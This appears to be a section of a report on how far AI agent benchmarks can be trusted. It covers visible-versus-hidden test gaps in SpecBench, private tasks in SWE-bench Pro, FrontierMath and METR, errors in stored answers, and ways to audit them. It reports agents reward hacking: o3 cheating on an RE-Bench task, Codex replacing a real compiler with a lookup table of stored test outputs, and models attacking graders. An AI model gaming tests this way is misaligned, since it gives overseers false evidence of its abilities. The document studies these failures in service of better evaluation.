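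A small replication shows that the rate of reward hacking can change a lot while the scoring function stays the same. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a participant gave o3 one RE-Bench task about optimising a training program. A model judge found reward hacking in all 10 runs. Telling the agent explicitly that it couldn't copy a reference model and had to do the training made no difference. Adding a sentence that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced the count to 3 out of 10. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but the experiment covered only one task.

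Studies that kept the tasks the same and changed only the agent's access give better evidence. Hardened Terminal-Bench graders stopped far fewer of Claude Opus 5's attacks when the model could read their code, and hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* nearly eliminated passes on impossible tasks. Hiding a grader evidently makes it harder to exploit, but these results don't show that agents try less often. Models told to cheat have also beaten some graders without seeing them.

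Hiding the grader also doesn't stop agents from finding the answer. Agents on SWE-bench Pro never received the tests, but many of their passes came from finding the developers' fix.

### What an agent builds for the tests it can see

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. Each of its 30 tasks is to build a whole program, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agent receives a specification and, on average, 59 tests that it can run while it works, each covering one feature. About 93 more tests, hidden from the agent, combine those features as a user might. In the database task, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test requires all three in one query.

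The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In the task of writing a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex compiled the visible test programs with a compiler already installed on the machine and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in this table and produced the stored output, much like the hypothetical lookup table for customers' ages. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

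Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program directing the agent picked the candidate with the best score on the visible tests, so it kept the table and discarded the compiler.

Δ is best read as the amount by which the visible score overstates how well the program works. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap" and take any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. But the hidden tests are harder, so an imperfect program written without gaming the tests will usually do worse on them too. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points. In the database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written each feature separately, with no shared way of keeping track of columns and tables. Zhao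 and colleagues don't consider that deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which fits poor design better than clever cheating.

The gap tends to be larger for bigger programs, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that nine in ten runs stay below.

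Showing the agent more tests didn't consistently solve the problem. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, rose by 25 for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They don't report running the agents with all the tests hidden, so the study can't show whether agents write better programs when they can't see any tests. Hiding all of them might well make the work worse, because tests help honest programmers find their mistakes. A benchmark can instead show some tests, hide others of the same difficulty, and publish both scores.

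### Who can check SWE-bench Pro's unpublished tasks

Three well-known benchmarks are partly closed to outsiders.

| Set | Tasks | Who has the tasks and the answers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public | 731 | Anyone | Everything |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | 858 | Scale AI | Nothing |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | 276 | Scale AI (the startups have their own code) | Published scores |
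| FrontierMath | 338 | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for part of the set | 12 public problems, published scores |
| METR's task suite | About 230 | METR | About 15% of the tasks, published results |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken comes from the 731 public tasks. The other 1,134 tasks, 61% of the benchmark, are not public. Scale AI built them by much the same process, so they probably have similar flaws, but outsiders can't confirm this or identify the flawed tasks.

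Because the public tasks are available, the Center for AI Safety could rerun them with its own setup. It measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, where OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Only Scale AI can check whether the private tasks leaked their fixes through the projects' histories, as the public ones did.

Outsiders can see scores for the commercial tasks but can't interpret them. A revised version of the benchmark's paper gives GPT-5 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 42.7% and 9.1%. The best public score at launch was 23.3%, so a change in the test setup may account for part of the gap. Scale Labs attributes the drop to the difficulty of business software. That probably explains part of it, but contamination could have raised the public scores, and unfair tests could have lowered the commercial ones. Unfair tests are unlikely to explain the whole drop,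 because if GPT-5 did 41.8% of the work correctly in both sets, the commercial tests would have to reject 62% of its correct work to produce a score of 15.7%.

Scale AI keeps the held-out set to check for overfitting. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on similar secret ones, its developer might have tuned it to the public ones. The comparison isn't perfect because the two sets come from different projects, but a much wider gap for one model than for others would be suspicious. Scale Labs says it won't put the held-out results on its public leaderboards, so readers can't make the comparison themselves.

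The held-out set is also less secret than the commercial one. Its tasks come from public projects and only Scale AI's choice of tasks is private, so a model may have read the fixes during training. Scale AI chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, because it expected developers of commercial models to avoid such code. OpenAI still found some signs of contamination in the public tasks, which come from projects with the same kind of licence.

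### FrontierMath's errors

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems written by experts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short function that returns its answer. The grader awards one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It doesn't check the method, so the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the problem makes sense and the stored answer is right.

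Many of the problems turned out to contain errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed on 12 June:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
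| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI had to correct or remove 147 of the 350 problems (42%). That is more than the third flagged in May, perhaps because the human review that followed found more errors or because the final count includes less serious ones.

Mutation testing would not find a wrong stored answer, because it treats the reference as correct. To find one, someone has to work through the mathematics again. The faulty Flipt task got into SWE-bench Pro because of the same limitation. Its reference was the developers' own fix, which was wrong.

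When a stored answer is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers, so fixing the stored answers should raise scores. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, reports that every model's score rose after the corrections and that the ranking of models changed little. If so, the errors had understated the models' mathematical ability without greatly distorting comparisons between them.

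Even a few public problems could have revealed that the set contained errors. Epoch AI released five representative problems at the start. If 42% of problems contained an error, the chance that at least one of the five did was 1 − 0.58⁵, or 93%. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, the first public example contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author confirmed the error after a reader pointed it out. But one error in five problems is compatible with almost any error rate, and apparently nobody had reported this one earlier, although the problem was public.

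OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has more access to it than other outsiders. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI can test any developer's model on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. An independent mathematician who wanted to audit the private problems would therefore need permission from OpenAI, whose own models are ranked on the benchmark.

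The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check, since a model that had learned from the other solutions should do worse on those 50 problems than on the other 250. But with only 50 problems, a model that scores around 60% could show a difference of up to about 15 points by chance. The check also works only if the two groups are equally hard, which outsiders can't judge.

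### METR's private tasks

METR bases its time horizon estimates on about 230 tasks, roughly 15% of them public, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Many of the tasks come from HCAST, which has 189 tasks in 78 families. Eleven of those families are public, including ones on building a simple web server, answering questions about scientific papers and breaking into a deliberately insecure database. *Think Fast* used those 11 families in its experiments.

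Outsiders can read the scoring functions of METR's public tasks and test them on incorrect submissions. Their findings may not hold for the secret tasks, because nothing suggests that METR chose the public task families at random.

They can also check METR's statistics without seeing the tasks. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor recalculated the trend without the tasks for which METR had estimated human completion times instead of measuring them, and found almost no change. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it uses the original verdicts, so it would still count any pass that a scoring function had wrongly given an agent.

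METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks to its original suite of 170, removed 15 and updated 53. In 40 of the updates, it changed the task's definition. It therefore removed or redefined 55 tasks, about a third of the original suite. Some of those changes may have corrected faulty graders and others may only have clarified instructions, but outsiders can't tell from the counts how many did each.

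Comparing results on public and private tasks can reveal contamination, but a difference can also have other causes. 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a third-party summary of METR's note, reports that most models do about equally well with or without the public tasks. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon falls by 40% without them, largely because of its high scores on RE-Bench. Those tasks might have been in its training data, it might have exploited their visible scoring functions, or it might simply be good at machine-learning research. Someone would have to read the runs to find out.

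### Ways to let outsiders check

An owner can show secret tasks to outside auditors who promise not to reveal them. Similar arrangements already protect AI companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems also signed non-disclosure agreements, as The Decoder reports. But there seems to be no published independent audit of the private tasks in any of the three benchmarks, though Epoch AI did its own review of FrontierMath.

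A few human auditors add little risk of contamination. If they use a language model to help, they should run it on their own machines or get its developer to promise not to keep the tasks. Trust is a harder problem, because the tasks' owner would probably choose and pay the auditors, and readers couldn't inspect the examples behind the verdict.

Retired tasks can supply those examples. Epoch AI removed 12 problems and METR removed 15 tasks in their latest revisions, and publishing them would not harm the current benchmarks. But tasks removed for their faults are weaker evidence about the remaining tasks than a random sample would be. If Scale AI published 50 random tasks from its held-out set and auditors found flaws in 15, the flawed share of the whole set would probably lie between 19% and 44%. For FrontierMath, the LessWrong post suggests that the agreement with OpenAI may rule out publishing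 problems even once every leading model can solve them.

Owners can publish error estimates without revealing any tasks. Epoch AI's count of corrected problems is one example, although it describes the old version. A mutation score would also be safe to publish, but the surviving mutants are more informative than the score, and a list of them would show attackers where the tests are weak. It would help more if the owner had people judge a random sample of an agent's passes and failures. In the earlier example, 54 of 64 passes were right and so were 6 of 36 failures. A reader who knew the score and those two shares could calculate

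c = 0.64 × 54/64 + 0.36 × 6/36 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60

without knowing a or r. Samples of 100 passes and 100 failures would give this figure a margin of about 5 points either way. The reader would still have to trust the owner's judges.

A cryptographic hash can prove that an owner hasn't changed the tests. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string. The owner publishes the string before testing any agents. If the owner later releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and compare. Before hashing the file, the owner has to add a long random number to it, because many FrontierMath answers are integers and without the number an attacker could hash guesses until one matched the string.

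The hash doesn't show whether the tests are good. FrontierMath's wrong answers would have had valid hashes. The hash is more useful when combined with random releases. If the owner publishes a separate hash for every task and lets a public lottery decide which tasks to open, the owner can't pick the best ones or repair them beforehand. It's unclear whether any maker of an agent benchmark has tried this.

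Secure hardware could let an auditor check tests that only their owner sees. Some processors can run a program in sealed memory and sign a statement of which program ran. The owner would load the tests and the reference solution, the auditor would load a mutation tool, and only an agreed summary would come out. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the summary would have to be brief enough not to leak the tests. This suits coverage and mutation testing, which are mechanical, better than specification checking, which requires judging whether a demand is fair. A language model could make that judgment inside the sealed environment, but the model auditors tested so far missed many known flaws and raised false alarms that people had to sort out. It is unclear whether anyone has checked a private agent benchmark this way.

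Publishing a benchmark's tasks and tests helps outsiders find errors, but it also risks contamination. Because SWE-bench Verified was entirely public, outsiders found hundreds of wrong patches and dozens of unfair tests, but models also learned some of its fixes. FrontierMath kept most of its problems secret, and its corrected version appeared about 19 months after the benchmark was announced in November 2024. An owner can also publish part of a set and keep the rest secret. If Scale AI released 50 random held-out tasks a year, outsiders would have 250 to audit after five years, and 608 would still be secret.
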